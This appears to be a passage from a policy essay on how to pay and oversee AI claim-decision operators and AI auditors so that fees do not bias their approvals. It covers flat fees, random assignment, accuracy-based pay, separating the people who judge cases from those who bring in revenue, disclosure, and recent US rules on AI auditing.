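A flat fee would be an inexpensive first step for the relief fund. At the neutral threshold, the fund pays $100 for each of 500 approvals, or $50,000. Paying $50 for each of the 1,000 claims, whether approved or denied, would cost the same, and the operator would no longer earn more by approving another 250.

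An operator paid a flat fee earns the most by spending as little as possible on each claim, so it may put in too little effort. If refusals take staff time to explain, it still has a reason to approve claims. Gujarat's old pollution audits show what can happen when a fee is too low to pay for the work and nobody checks it. A flat fee also does little when the client wants a particular answer, because the operator can still lose the next contract for giving a different one.

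Random assignment addresses that pressure. An insurer or regulator could assign coding firms to hospitals instead of letting each hospital choose. In the relief fund, assigning claims at random between two operators would also let an auditor compare their approval rates. If each handled 500 claims and one approved 50 percent while the other approved 58 percent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. A blind re-review could then show which operator was right, which the gap alone would not.

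The fund would have to connect its files to two systems and manage two contracts, and it couldn't give all the work to the better operator. Some cases also need a specialist. Nobody seems to have tested random assignment with AI operators.

A common fund is most useful when many companies need the same kind of check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI auditing, where companies now mostly choose and pay their own auditors. Companies would pay compulsory fees into the fund, and its administrator would choose the auditor and pay for completed stages of work. The auditor would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

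The proposal borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises US financial auditors and collects compulsory fees from the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues note that such a fund needs a law to make companies pay, reserves, and its own independent audit. This would be excessive for a single relief fund, which can hire its own auditor.

### Penalties, accuracy pay and waiting for the truth

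The Gujarat auditors already risked losing their livelihood for a false report, so the threat of a penalty wasn't enough without regular checks. If a penalty is large enough to outweigh the fee but applies only to wrong approvals, the operator will refuse valid claims that look doubtful. It will also charge more to cover the risk, and a small firm may be unable to pay.

Paying operators for accuracy on both approvals and refusals avoids the first problem. The relief fund could re-review a random 20 percent of all its claims and pay accurate operators $60 per claim and inaccurate ones $40. At $50 each, the re-reviews would cost $10,000. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent cost the fund $175,000 in invalid claims and extra fees, so the re-reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented a small part of that loss.

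Gujarat's formula is useful here because it penalized a consistent tilt more than random error. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the colleges' across nine pollutants, so readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low. But it also graded auditors against one another, and grading that way requires several operators and wouldn't catch a tilt they all shared. An operator could also learn to predict the reviewers' habits instead of the truth, so the fund would have to check its reviewers too.

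Lenders could instead hold back part of the fee until the borrower repays. At a 10 percent cost of capital, $100 paid in three years is worth about $75 today, so the operator would ask for about $133 to replace each $100 held back. Bank loan officers also responded less to rewards that came later. And because lenders don't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem), the delay can discourage wrong approvals but not wrong refusals.

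New York's 2008 agreement took the opposite approach and made sellers pay the agencies early. The two approaches are compatible because each stops the fee from depending only on the answer. An operator could collect a flat fee for the work immediately and a bonus for accuracy later.

### Separating the scorer from the biller, and disclosure

The comparison of two departments is the best evidence for separating the people who judge cases from the people who bring in revenue. The surveillance staff were more accurate, even though the ratings staff were widely thought to have better pay and more people. An AI operator could hide revenue figures from the team that trains the model and sets the threshold, or let the payer set the threshold.

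Separating the teams duplicates some work, and it achieves little unless the independent team can block a decision. The rating agency had the surveillance figures and apparently ignored them. DxID's client, Group Health, likewise submitted diagnoses that its own reviewers had rejected.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest for the person who receives the advice. The public knew for decades that sellers paid for ratings, and investors still relied on them. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a warning and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. In theory, ending the conflict can even hurt the buyer. In some cases of the economic model in *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), an adviser's hidden motives benefit the buyer because they lead the adviser to provide more information.

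Disclosure to a payer or auditor is more useful because they can act on it. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies report their fees, assumptions and every discretionary change to a model's output. An AI operator could give the payer the same information, along with its threshold. Publishing the threshold to everyone would be riskier because people could adjust applications to pass it, as officials in Colombia did with the poverty score.

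### What current rules require

Six US federal agencies adopted a rule in 2024 for the automated systems that mortgage lenders use to estimate home values. Lenders must have controls that guard against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, and test random samples. The rule lets lenders design these controls, so it doesn't specifically ban a fee that depends on the valuation.

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make the decision. This requirement is similar to the clinician review in Medicare's WISeR pilot and has the same weakness if the reviewer's employer earns more from a refusal.

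Newer state laws deal with the auditors. A California law of September 2026 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. It bars them from conducting a covered audit if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for an official designation but doesn't require companies to use designated auditors. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only for developers of the largest AI models and only for catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

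BSA, a software industry group, called SB 813 premature because California hadn't decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine. The objection has some merit, because an auditor can't judge whether a threshold is too low until someone has decided how bad each kind of error is. But neither California law seems to stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, which is how Gujarat's plants got their false passes.
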